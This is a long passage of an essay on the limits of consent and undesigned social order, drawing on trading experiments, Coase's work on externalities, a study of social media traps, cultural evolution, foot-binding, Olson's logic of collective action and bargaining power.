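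Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but fixing the several they found did not change the result. They then built a simple model with a single worthwhile trade and any number of extra traders who ought to stay out of the market. Even in the worst case, random bidding captured about 80% of the possible gain on average. For the published experiment, they used five patterns of supply and demand, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), and compared human traders with two kinds of random trader. Random traders that could not bid at a loss performed about as well as people, while those that could bid anything did badly. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came mainly from the rules of the auction.

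Gjerstad and Shachat think this conclusion is wrong, because the restriction that produced the result was not a rule of the auction. An auctioneer can sensibly stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, the auctioneer would have to question her about her wants, search her for cash and confiscate the excess. The restriction instead describes traders who have the sense to refuse a bad deal. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices settled as human traders' prices do. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices, a measure of their spread, was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for human traders.

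Gjerstad and Shachat seem to be right about the restriction, and Sunder later comes close to agreeing. He writes that he and Gode assume traders with "the judgment to avoid losses", and that the freedom to refuse doesn't help buyers who don't know what a good is worth to them. The experiment is still striking evidence about one step of the argument from consent. If people can recognise and refuse a losing trade, they can capture nearly all the gains in such an auction without being clever or greedy. But Gode and Sunder built the earlier steps into the program. When they removed the restriction, the traders still consented to every deal they made, but often lost by it.

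The 99% figure is limited in two other ways. It measures the traders' total profit, not how that profit was divided among them. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) reports that the random traders did worse than human ones on profit dispersion, which compares each trader's profit with what theory predicts for that trader. The experimenters also told every trader what each unit was worth, which people outside a laboratory have to work out for themselves.

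### Where consent falls short

Buyers make mistakes, but they gradually get better at buying things that they buy often and whose effects they notice soon. Someone who finds a novel dull, for example, can avoid the author in future. Experience helps much less with a pension, an operation or a first cigarette. Sellers who profit from a mistake also have a reason to encourage it. Defenders of markets can reply that a rival has a reason to expose the mistake, but this depends on someone having a better product to sell, and cigarette companies gain little by explaining addiction. Defenders can also reply, often correctly, that an official who overrules the buyer may know even less about what she wants.

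A person may also agree because the alternatives are terrible. Suppose a motorist breaks down in the desert, and the owner of the only garage for a hundred miles charges 500 for a tow. The motorist pays and is better off than if he had stayed in the heat. His consent is good evidence that he prefers the tow to the heat, but it is hardly evidence that he approves of the price, and even less that he approves of there being only one garage. Now suppose the garage owner had caused the breakdown by scattering nails on the road. The motorist would still agree to the tow, and both of them would still be better off than they were just after the puncture. But the motorist would have lost 500 and a tyre since that morning. Anyone who argues from consent therefore has to specify which starting point counts and who is allowed to change it.

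When a seller has market power, trade can leave possible gains unrealized, even if every buyer is well informed. Suppose a publisher has the sole right to a book that costs 6 to print. One reader would pay 20 for it and another would pay 12. At a price just under 12, the publisher sells two copies and makes almost 12. At a price just under 20, it sells one copy and makes almost 14, so it chooses the higher price. The second reader goes without a book that she values at twice its cost. Everyone who traded did so freely and gained, but a possible gain of 6 was lost. The publisher would sell the second reader a cheaper copy if it could tell the two apart, but the first reader has good reason to pretend to value the book at only 12.

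Bluffing can also waste gains between just two people. As Sunder notes, the economist Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that traders have an incentive to misreport what they want. Ben might insist he won't go above 13 while Sara insists she can't go below 18. If neither gives way, they lose a gain of 8 that both knew was probably there.

### A loss to the neighbour, and Coase's reply

Sara and Ben's sale is not a Pareto improvement if it leaves someone else worse off. Suppose the book teaches beginners to play the trumpet, and Ben's neighbour would pay 10 to avoid hearing him practise.

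| | Gain or loss from the sale |
|---|---|
| Sara | +3 |
| Ben | +5 |
| Neighbour | −10 |
| Total | −2 |

Sara and Ben have made no mistake and neither has power over the other, but the sale reduces total value by 2. Someone who refuses to add up different people's gains and losses can't call the sale an overall loss, but can't call it a Pareto improvement either, because the neighbour is worse off. If the neighbour lost only 6, the total would rise by 2, but the sale still wouldn't be a Pareto improvement.

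Economists had usually concluded that the government should tax such harm, forbid it or make the person who causes it pay. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this treats harm as something one side does to the other. Silencing Ben would harm him too. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and he argued that the parties would do this by themselves if bargaining cost them nothing.

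The sale is worth 8 to Sara and Ben together, and preventing it is worth 10 to the neighbour. If Ben has a right to play, the neighbour can offer 9 to call off the sale, with 3.50 going to Sara and 5.50 to Ben. All three prefer that to the sale. If the neighbour has a right to quiet instead, Sara and Ben can offer at most 8 for permission, which isn't enough. In both cases Sara keeps the book. Here the law affects only whether the neighbour has to pay 9, though that matters a great deal to the neighbour. The law can also affect the outcome, because bargaining, like buying, gives more weight to people with more money. A poorer neighbour who hated the noise just as much might have only 5 to spend, which wouldn't be enough to stop the sale if Ben had a right to play.

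Coase's example was a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means giving up that payment. Under either rule, he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. Coase admitted that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to extract a bigger payment, but he treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries that would not affect the final bargain. That seems too relaxed, because people who can charge for stopping a nuisance have a reason to start one.

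Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic" and spent the later part of the paper on what happens without it, though people often cite him for the claim that bargaining takes care of externalities. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A bargain happens only if it is worth more than the cost of doing all this. Suppose that instead of one neighbour who loses 10, Ben has a hundred who lose 0.10 each. To outbid Sara and Ben, they would each have to put in about 0.09, and contacting all hundred would cost more than the whole sum at stake. Each neighbour could also leave the others to pay. So the sale goes ahead, and total value falls by 2.

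Coase's example of such a case was smoke, which can affect a vast number of people engaged in all sorts of activities. He thought government regulation could well do better than the market there. But he also thought economists tended to overrate regulation, since officials are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors. Doing nothing, in his view, would often be cheapest. He held that choosing the best arrangement required studying how each one works in practice. Throughout, he judged arrangements by the value of production at market prices and set aside "questions of equity". So even when bargaining works perfectly, it secures the outcome people would pay the most for.

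### Social media as a collective trap

Some products impose externalities on people because they don't buy them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this effect among American college students who use TikTok and Instagram. Economists usually measure what a free product is worth to people by asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up. That method compares using the product with being the only person who doesn't. If being left out is unpleasant, the answer will be high even for someone who wishes the product had never existed.

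The researchers therefore made each student several offers, each lasting four weeks. One was to deactivate their own account while everyone else stayed. Another was to deactivate it when all the other participating students at their university had received a similar offer. The last was to have every participating student's account deactivated, including their own. To keep the answers honest, the researchers told students that a computer would set a real payment, and that those selected would get it only if they had said they would accept that amount or less. They promised to carry out one of the group offers at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students.

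| Offer for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | ask for $55 | ask for $47 |
| Leave when the others have also had an offer | ask for $39 | ask for $37 |
| Everyone leaves | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, estimate what TikTok is worth to its average user in their sample. The usual measure, which assumes that everyone else stays on the platform, puts it at $55 a month. But the same user would pay $24 a month for everyone to leave, themselves included. In the researchers' model, the $79 difference is the cost of being left out. For Instagram, that cost is $53. These figures are rough because a student's friends are not all on one campus. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave. People who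 don't use the platforms were even keener, and including them raises the average amount people would pay to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps to test whether students simply dislike technology companies, or other people staring at their phones. Students put a large positive value on everyone having the apps. Users who wanted a platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave as their main reason.

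The result is less reliable as an estimate for students in general. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Respondents to the Instagram survey also gave the mass deactivation only about a 45% chance of happening, although those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it.

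Although 60% of the students who use TikTok would pay for a shared month off, Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 33% would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may want a break from TikTok more than its abolition. The evidence for a collective trap is therefore good for a large minority of these students, but weaker for the majority that the definition requires.

Even a large minority is a problem for the argument from consent. These students may understand what they are getting, and nobody forces them to open the app. Each is better off using it, given that the others do. But other people's use has made abstaining worse, so consent shows only that these students prefer using the app to being left out. They are like the motorist after the puncture, except that the harm comes from other users, who don't intend it.

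Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by improving its product or by making life worse for people who don't have it. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from Android phones in green, so that iPhone users can see who doesn't own one.

If bargaining were free, the students who want a shared break could pay the others to join them whenever the break was worth more to them than it cost the rest. In practice they face the costs Coase listed, including that of checking that nobody logs back in. The researchers planned to check by inspecting profiles and demanding screenshots of phone use. Bursztyn and colleagues favour regulating the design features that make people afraid of being left out. The officials who would write and enforce such rules are fallible, as Coase warned, but restricting one feature takes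 much less knowledge than designing a replacement for the platform.

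## Law, conventions and customs that nobody designed

Sara and Ben could trade a book only because rules already established that it was Sara's and that it became Ben's when he paid. Another rule determined whether the neighbour had a right to quiet. Legislatures write some of these rules, but many others grew out of custom, or out of lawsuits that people brought for their own reasons. Nobody buys a custom, so no price measures how much people want it. If undesigned rules suit people's values, some process other than pricing must separate the good rules from the bad.

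### How a rule spreads

The explanation usually proposed for undesigned laws and customs is cultural evolution, which requires variation, copying and unequal spread. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, traces how Hayek came to explain morals and law this way. In Hayek's account, much of the variation came from rule-breakers who bartered with outsiders, claimed land as their own or lent money at interest, all of which custom had forbidden. They acted for their own advantage and had no theory about the good of the community. Others imitated them, and their children grew up with the new practices. A new practice could then spread further than its rivals for several reasons.

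People may copy whoever is doing well. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints passages from *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich gives spices as an example. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman collected 4,578 traditional recipes and found that cooks in hotter countries use more spices, and more of the ones that kill bacteria best. They guess that struggling families imitated healthier ones, without anyone knowing about bacteria. Another possible explanation is that spices are cheaper where they grow.

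Courts can also filter out bad rules. In the 2009 debate on Cato Unbound, the legal scholar John Hasnas argued that a harsh or unfair rule leads to conflict and then to lawsuits, each of which is a chance to try a different rule. Suppose people bring ten suits a year under rule A and two a year under rule B, and each suit has a one-in-twenty chance of making the court switch to the other rule. Rule A then lasts about two years at a time and rule B about ten, so B is in force five-sixths of the time, even if no judge thinks it is the better rule.

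Hayek relied most on competition between groups. He thought that groups with useful rules grew in wealth and population while others shrank or disappeared. As Caldwell notes, critics object that biologists have largely discredited selection between groups, and that the idea fits badly with Hayek's insistence on explaining society through individuals. The biologists' worry is that if a practice helps the group but puts the person who follows it at a disadvantage, people who shirk will do better than their neighbours, and the practice may die out inside the group before the group can benefit. Hayek replied that group selection matters for culture even if it matters little for genes. That reply is plausible where people conform to those around them or punish those who don't, but conformity and punishment can also preserve bad practices.

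### The knowledge in a recipe

Hayek believed that surviving rules contain knowledge that their followers lack. He wrote that early in human history there was probably "much more 'intelligence' incorporated in the system of rules" than in people's thoughts about their surroundings. The best support for this is Henrich's account of manioc (cassava), a starchy root that grows where few other crops will.

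Bitter varieties of manioc release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, leave the solids for two more days, then bake them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent the vomiting that comes with acute poisoning, but enough cyanide would remain to cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis after some years.

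Henrich asks what would happen if a sceptical mother tested the recipe. She would probably conclude that it was meant to remove the bitter taste, drop the steps that didn't affect the taste, and gain several hours a day for her children. Her family would fall ill only years later, when she would have little reason to suspect a food they had eaten all along. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that a person following it can't readily work out what each step is for. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* adds that people who process the root this way explain it by saying "this is our culture".

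Africa offers a rough comparison, because cassava arrived there only in the seventeenth century, without the method for processing it, and poisoning still occurs. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes konzo, a sudden paralysis of the legs that researchers associate with a monotonous diet of bitter cassava, and reports that even healthy children in affected parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo show impaired cognition. But people have also been poisoned when they knew how to process the crop. A reader of the blog post *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* quoted the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. According to Rosling, everyone in the area knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but after a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices for the processed crop. Poor farmers sold all they had, came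 home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin dispute how blindly the Tukanoans follow their bread-making custom. They asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich used, whether the final wait changes the flavour. Dufour replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and that it takes time but little effort. So the laborious steps have an obvious benefit, and the step with the hidden benefit is easy and improves the bread. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like sour bread only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by giving both kinds to people from other cultures.

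Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, help show how such a recipe could develop. In their simplified version, peeling removes half of the cyanide, a day's soaking removes 31% of what is left, and boiling removes 45% of the rest. Grating removes none by itself, but they assume that it raises the effect of soaking to 41%. Peeling and boiling leave 27.5% of the original cyanide, adding soaking reduces that to 19%, and grating before the soak reduces it to 16%. A cook can adopt the four steps in 24 orders, and in the 12 where she adopts soaking before grating, every addition makes the food safer. Fogarty and Hoyle chose their numbers for illustration, but the example suggests that nobody had to invent the whole recipe at once, provided that something rewarded each improvement. Reduced bitterness could reward the early steps, and sourness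 could perhaps reward the last.

Whichever explanation is right, the recipe benefits the people who follow it, and they would presumably approve of it if they knew the chemistry. But the knowledge it contains is about how to avoid poison, and the Tukanoans already wanted to be healthy. A custom that helps people reach a goal they all share is not much evidence that customs also lead to good choices between goals on which people disagree.

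Some customs may even depend on people misunderstanding them. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this worked by making their choices random. Suppose the herd can be in either of two valleys and learns to avoid the one that hunters favour. If hunters choose the east valley 70% of the time, the herd will stay in the west and they will find it only 30% of the time. Hunters who toss a coin will find it half the time. Henrich thinks that if the Naskapi had stopped believing in the bones, they would have gone back to trusting their hunches and eaten less. Endorsement is harder to apply here, because an informed hunter would reject the belief that the bones show where the caribou are, but might still use them to make his choices random.

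### What selection rewards

Notre Dame's essay objects that a tradition that survives because it helps people live and reproduce may be no more moral, truthful or pleasant than one that died out. Hayek conceded much of this in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Caldwell quotes him as saying that social evolution brings more knowledge but no guarantee that the new state "will give us more satisfaction than the old". Hayek also thought that people disliked many of the rules that made their societies rich, because those rules suppress older instincts such as solidarity within a small band.

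Customs that make a population grow can leave its people less satisfied than their neighbours. Two hypothetical valleys each hold 1,000 people. In the first, customs favour early marriage and hard work, the population grows by 2% a year, and people rate their lives at 5 out of 10. In the second, the population is steady and people rate their lives at 8. After a century the first valley has about 7,200 people and the second still has 1,000. The average rating across both has fallen from 6.5 to about 5.4, although neither valley's customs nor its own rating has changed.

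When people copy the successful, the result stays closer to what they want, because they choose whom to copy. But they have to judge success by what they can see, such as a neighbour's herd. Where lawsuits change the law, a rule lasts if it leaves nobody with both a grievance and the means to sue. A rule that shuts its victims out of court faces no suits from them, so the rule in the earlier example could last indefinitely.

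### Driftwood and other conventions

Many rules spread without even helping people survive better than rival rules would. A convention is a practice that each person follows because others do, such as driving on the left. The economist Robert Sugden opened his 1989 article *Spontaneous Order* with an example from a Yorkshire fishing village. After a storm, the first person to reach a stretch of shore could gather the driftwood there into piles. If he put two stones on top of a pile, it was his unless he left it there for more than two further tides.

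Suppose two villagers both want a pile worth 10. If both insist on having it, they fight, and each loses 5 on average. If one insists and the other gives way, the first gets 10 and the second gets nothing. If both give way, they share it. Each does best by doing the opposite of what the other is expected to do, and any visible difference between them can settle who insists and who gives way. The rule "the first to arrive keeps it" is self-enforcing once everyone expects it, but so would be "the older man keeps it".

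This reasoning doesn't show that the best convention will emerge. Giving the wood to the coldest household might do more good, but villagers would argue about who was coldest, while they can usually see who came first. Sugden argued that conventions spread when people can easily extend them to new cases by analogy. First come, first served works for driftwood, seats and parking spaces alike. Its wide use is little evidence that it is fair, and it has drawbacks, such as giving people a reason to go out in a storm to reach the beach before their neighbours.

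Sugden also explained why conventions come to feel binding. A villager who respects other people's stones wants them to respect his. He resents anyone who robs his pile, and he expects the same resentment if he robs theirs. Before long the village regards taking marked wood as wrong, and in Sugden's view that moral force doesn't depend on the convention serving the general welfare. If surveyed, the villagers would strongly approve of keeping to the rule. But people can approve of keeping to a rule that everyone follows and still wish everyone followed a different one, particularly if the existing rule always favours somebody else.

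### Punishment can sustain almost any custom

Conventions like the driftwood rule need no police, because breaking one usually leaves the rule-breaker worse off even without punishment. Other customs require a sacrifice every time people comply, so punishment has to sustain them. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe why this is puzzling. Punishing a rule-breaker takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so a person who obeys the rule but leaves the punishing to others does better than one who punishes.

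Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) that cooperation can evolve in large groups if people punish both those who don't cooperate and those who fail to punish. The same kind of punishment can also sustain behavior other than cooperation.

Suppose a village expects everyone to wear a heavy collar all summer. A villager loses 5 points by wearing it and 8 by being punished for refusing. Punishing a refuser loses her 1 point, and failing to punish loses her 2. Each villager therefore does better by wearing the collar and by helping to punish anyone who refuses. So everyone wears the collar, and since nobody refuses, nobody loses anything by punishing.

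Her choice doesn't depend on whether the collars do any good. Any benefit or harm comes from the whole village wearing them, and one person's collar hardly changes it.

| Effect on each villager of everyone wearing collars | Her total if she complies | Her total if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 9 | +4 | +1 |
| None | −5 | −8 |
| Loss of 3 | −8 | −11 |

In every row, complying leaves a villager 3 better off than refusing. The custom is just as secure in the bottom row as in the top row, even though each villager in the bottom row is 8 worse off than if the custom had never existed.

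Suppose the penalties are proportional to the share of villagers who enforce the custom. The penalty for refusing to wear a collar falls below 5 when fewer than five-eighths of them enforce it, and villagers are then better off refusing. In a neighbouring village where nobody enforces collars, a lone villager who starts punishing people for not wearing them only loses 1 each time. Two villages whose people have identical wants can therefore have opposite customs. The custom in the first village does respond to wants a little, since it would collapse if people's dislike of wearing a collar rose above 8. But if their dislike rose only from 5 to 7, they would all keep wearing collars.

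Boyd and Richerson's result is about which customs can last, so it can't be used to estimate how many real customs are useless. Competition between groups might remove the worst ones, as Hayek would expect, because a village that wastes its effort on collars should lose ground to one that puts it into irrigation. But that could take centuries, and it works only if the custom weakens the group enough to affect the competition.

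### Foot-binding and the pledge

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet in childhood to keep them tiny, which caused severe pain and left many women barely able to walk. The practice then ended in a single generation. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains both facts by treating footbinding as a marriage convention. Families thought a girl needed bound feet to attract a husband. A family that stopped binding alone would spare its daughter the pain but might leave her unmarried, so each family continued because the others did. Mackie traces the origin of the practice to female slavery under the empire and to men's wish to be sure that their children were their own. He adds that people were caught in a belief trap, a belief they dared not test because the consequences of being wrong would be too severe.

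The numbers from the collar example also illustrate how reformers could break such a convention. Suppose that binding does a family 5 units of harm, and that leaving a daughter's feet unbound does it 8 units multiplied by the share of families who insist on bound feet in a bride. In a district of 80 families, one that stops alone avoids 5 units of harm but expects almost 8. If 30 families stop together and promise to let their sons marry girls with natural feet, 50 of the 80 still insist, and the expected harm from stopping falls to 5, the same as from binding. If one more family joins, it falls to 4.9, and stopping becomes the better choice for every family, including those that never joined. The reformers would need well under half the district, as long as their members promised both to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to let their sons marry girls with natural feet.

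Chinese reformers formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. They also ran education campaigns and used foreign disapproval. In a 1996 article, Mackie recommended the same methods against female genital cutting in Africa. Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had invented the pledge without having heard of the article, and that nearby villages were adopting it.

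Economic change, as well as pledges, may have helped end footbinding in China. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that binding kept girls sitting at work such as spinning, and that it faded when factory cloth made their labour less valuable. If they are right, this explains much of the decline that Mackie attributes to coordination. Researchers also disagree about how well the convention theory explains genital cutting.

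Either explanation counts against treating a long-lived custom as a store of values. Parents before and after foot-binding ended presumably wanted much the same for their daughters. In UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10*, Mackie makes this point about female genital cutting, which parents choose "because they love their daughters" and will give up for the same reason. A thousand years of foot-binding showed that parents wanted their daughters to marry well, but not that they valued bound feet or would have chosen to make marriage depend on them.

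### Can "spontaneous" tell good orders from bad?

It is hard to say whether foot-binding came to a spontaneous end. Each family decided for itself whether to pledge, but the organisers had a moral ideal and a plan for changing society. The lawyer Timothy Sandefur argued on Cato Unbound that such questions have no answer, because any action looks designed from close up and spontaneous from far enough away. When an executive imposes a new filing system, the firm's clerks experience it as a plan, while an economist sees it as one more experiment in the market.

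Sandefur illustrated the difficulty with an architect laying out a college campus. A follower of Hayek advises her to wait a year, see where students walk, and pave those paths. When she comes back to pave them, he tells her to wait again, because the students and their routes have changed. Eventually someone has to decide where the paths go. Sandefur argued that if such decisions count as part of the spontaneous order, Hayek's theory can't be used to criticise any plan, and if they don't, it rules out every reform.

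Hasnas answered that the two kinds of order differ in whether some person or body has authority to choose for the whole, as in a firm but not in a market. An observer who steps back from the firm to the market is looking at a different order, so the wider view doesn't turn one kind into the other. This seems right, and it leaves the distinction usable. By this test, the pledge societies were designed organisations within a marriage market that nobody ran.

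Being able to distinguish spontaneous orders from designed ones doesn't show that spontaneous orders are better, and Hasnas agreed that spontaneity alone doesn't make them good. He favoured them because he thought they did more for peaceful cooperation, a value he defended separately. He argued that common law tends to get rid of oppressive rules through litigation, while legislation lets interested parties entrench them. He claimed that almost all rules designed to exploit people began as legislation.

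Sandefur, like diZerega, used slavery as a counterexample. Its defenders appealed to the hidden wisdom of an evolved way of life, while the abolitionists wanted to change it by design. Hasnas replied that lawmakers stepped in when the custom began to weaken. He argued that Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act as belief in slavery's legitimacy was eroding, and that southern states passed segregation laws because private prejudice could not keep the races apart by itself. Early colonial history gives Hasnas some further support. English law had based a child's status on the father's, but in 1662 Virginia's assembly based it on the mother's, so the children of enslaved women were slaves whoever their fathers were. But Hasnas also accepted that a spontaneous legal order will tolerate an injustice for as long as the vast majority of the community finds it acceptable, which would leave enslaved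 people waiting for majority opinion to change.

Sandefur's other example is nineteenth-century California, where, he wrote, courts kept Chinese residents from using the law by extending existing rules in just the piecemeal way that Hayek recommended. In the best-known decision, *People v. Hall* (1854), the state's supreme court barred Chinese witnesses from testifying against white defendants. It stretched a statute that already excluded Black and Native American witnesses, so legislators and judges share the blame. Either way, the rule silenced the people with the most reason to challenge it, and Hasnas's argument depends on those people being able to sue.

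Neither man had the data to settle whether courts or legislatures correct unjust rules faster. The answer probably varies with who can sue and who can vote. They ended up close together on the philosophical question. Both judged orders by moral standards that they defended independently, and neither treated the fact that an order had grown without a plan as a justification for it. Bruce Caldwell, who also took part in the exchange, thought they were asking too much of Hayek, whom he read as a scientist explaining where morals came from rather than a philosopher justifying them.

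### Hanson on cultural drift

If selection once kept customs useful, they might decay when selection weakens. Robin Hanson, the economist from Miller's seminar, thinks this has been happening for more than a century. Hanson's *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a driver, who stays on the road only if she can see and steer quickly enough for her speed. Similarly, a culture stays adaptive only if it has enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and with its own random changes.

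Hanson argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago and that all of them have since worsened. The world then had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change, the population took about a thousand years to double, and war, famine and disease destroyed groups whose customs served them badly. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. States merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, which have given way to a single culture shared by elites everywhere. Cultures now hardly ever die, and activists win admiration by changing norms for reasons unrelated to survival.

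Hanson exempts technology and business methods, because one person or firm can vary them without waiting for everyone else. He sees the problem in norms that people must share, such as those about marriage, schooling and status. His main evidence is falling fertility. If it continues, he expects population and then innovation to decline, while insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, eventually make up most of the world's population. A group of 400,000 that doubled every twenty years would pass 13 billion after three centuries, if the trend could last that long.

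*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, considers the link between population and innovation the weakest step in his argument. Hanson relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who says that their results are not a forecast. The essay also quotes Boyd and Richerson, whose work underlies much of Hanson's theory. Boyd thinks that progress depends much less on the number of people now that there are scientific institutions than it did when villagers improved their tools by chance. "I think 10 billion is a lot of people," he says, and he would worry more at 100,000. Hanson responds that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive in time. The essay called this doubt pessimistic given recent progress in AI, and progress since then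 has made it harder to sustain.

Cheaper research would not by itself fix bad norms, so the rest of Hanson's argument could hold despite this objection. Other critics question whether a culture has to die for its errors to disappear. People can also notice that a custom harms them and change it, as they now change crops and medicines. This works best when people can see the harm and trace it to a cause, and the manioc case shows that they can't always do so.

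Hanson also judges customs by whether they are likely to persist and multiply, which is what he means by "adaptive", rather than by whether people want them. He lists more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war and dominance, among the likely effects of weaker selection, and many people would call those improvements. Some of what he calls drift may therefore be customs changing to suit the people who live under them, now that famine and conquest no longer limit their choices. He answers that lineages with maladaptive customs disappear, along with whatever they cared about. This is a serious point about the distant future, and it gives people a reason to care whether their customs can last, but it doesn't make lasting customs good. Two of the remedies he considers, more poverty and more war, would do harm that he himself calls severe. The parents who pledged to stop binding their daughters'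 feet were cultural activists too, and their custom changed without a rival population replacing them.

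## How undesigned processes come to favour narrow interests

A family that joined a pledge society benefited directly, because the other members' sons would now marry its daughters. People who want to change other harmful rules often get no such benefit. This gives an opportunity to narrow interests, which are groups that gain from an outcome while a larger number of people lose.

### Ten producers, ten million consumers

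In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each can enjoy the result without helping. Suppose a limit on food imports is worth $1 million a year to each of ten producers and costs ten million consumers $2 a year each. The producers gain $10 million and the consumers lose $20 million, a net loss of $10 million.

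Suppose also that $100,000 of lobbying, by either side, changes the chance that the rule survives by 20 percentage points. That change is worth $200,000 to a single producer, who would gain even after paying for all the lobbying. The consumers could raise $100,000 by giving a cent each, and the campaign would be worth 40 cents to each of them. But one consumer's cent changes the chance of success by only two in a hundred million, which is worth four millionths of a cent to her, so she is better off keeping it whatever the others do. She may never hear of the rule, since finding out about it could take time worth more than $2.

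The rule fails the tests of both match and responsiveness for the consumers. If the cost to each consumer doubled, their total loss would rise to $40 million, but each would still have almost no reason to give her cent to the campaign. Both sides would gain from a bargain of the kind Coase described, in which each consumer paid $1.50 and each producer received $1.5 million for giving up the rule. But nobody can collect the money, for the same reason that nobody can fund the campaign.

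Stewart (2017) states in *The Self-Organizing Society* that, in general, an action that burdens the person taking it but benefits others will persist only if that person captures enough of the benefit to make up for the burden. A consumer who fights the import rule captures one ten-millionth of the total gain to consumers.

Olson thought that even the ten producers would lobby less than was in their joint interest, because each would try to leave the cost to the others. But ten firms can see which of them isn't paying. He expected large groups to organise mainly when they could compel people to contribute, as a union can where membership is a condition of the job, or could offer members extra benefits such as cheap insurance. This somewhat underrates people's willingness to contribute without such incentives. Millions vote, march and give to campaigns although none of them expects to change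 the result alone. Olson's argument shows that large groups are at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that they always lose.

Defenders of undesigned order can answer that the consumers never agreed to pay the extra $2. Customs officers enforce the rule, so it is a failure of legislation rather than of voluntary exchange. Without the law, the producers would have to agree among themselves to keep prices up, and each would profit by quietly undercutting the others. Hasnas similarly argued that legislation lets interested parties entrench oppressive rules.

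This is a good reason to limit what legislatures can hand out. But someone has to defend the limit, and a consumer who does so again spends her own time and money and shares the benefit with ten million others. Legislation is also less planned than the answer implies. If a hundred industries each win a rule like this one, every consumer loses $200 a year. No legislator voted for that total, which is the undesigned result of a hundred separate campaigns.

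### The side that can wait

Some rules favour one side even though everyone affected accepts the deals that produce them. In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight argued that institutions are largely by-products of people's attempts to get a bigger share for themselves, and that any benefit to the whole community is incidental. Which custom emerges depends on who had more bargaining power, and much of that power comes from being able to hold out longer without a deal.

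Suppose a landowner and a harvest worker have to divide a crop worth 100. They take turns making offers, one a day. The owner has a full barn, so an amount received tomorrow is worth 90% as much to him as the same amount today. The worker is short of food, and for him it is worth only 80% as much. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how to work out the split. Let *x* be the owner's share when the owner makes the offer, and *y* the worker's share when the worker does. The owner has to offer only enough to make waiting pointless for the worker, which is 0.8*y*, and the worker has to offer only 0.9*x*. So

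*x* = 100 − 0.8*y* and *y* = 100 − 0.9*x*,

which gives *x* ≈ 71. If the owner makes the first offer, he gets 71 and the worker accepts 29 on the first day. Neither of them actually waits, because both know who could. If the worker were as patient as the owner, the owner would get about 53.

If most owners have full barns and most workers don't, most pairs will agree on a similar split. Newcomers learn what to expect, and a worker who asks for half begins to look unreasonable. A split of seven parts to the owner and three to the worker becomes the custom, and people may then apply it even when the owner is poor and the worker is well fed. Knight's account is compatible with Sugden's point that people follow a convention because others do. But to explain why one convention wins out over others, Sugden looked at how easily people can extend it to new cases, while Knight looked at who gains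 from it.

Both parties are better off than with no deal, so checking that they consented would not reveal a problem. Yet the worker gets less when he needs more, which is the wrong way round. If he were so hungry that a share tomorrow was worth only half as much to him as the same share today, he would get 9 instead of 29.

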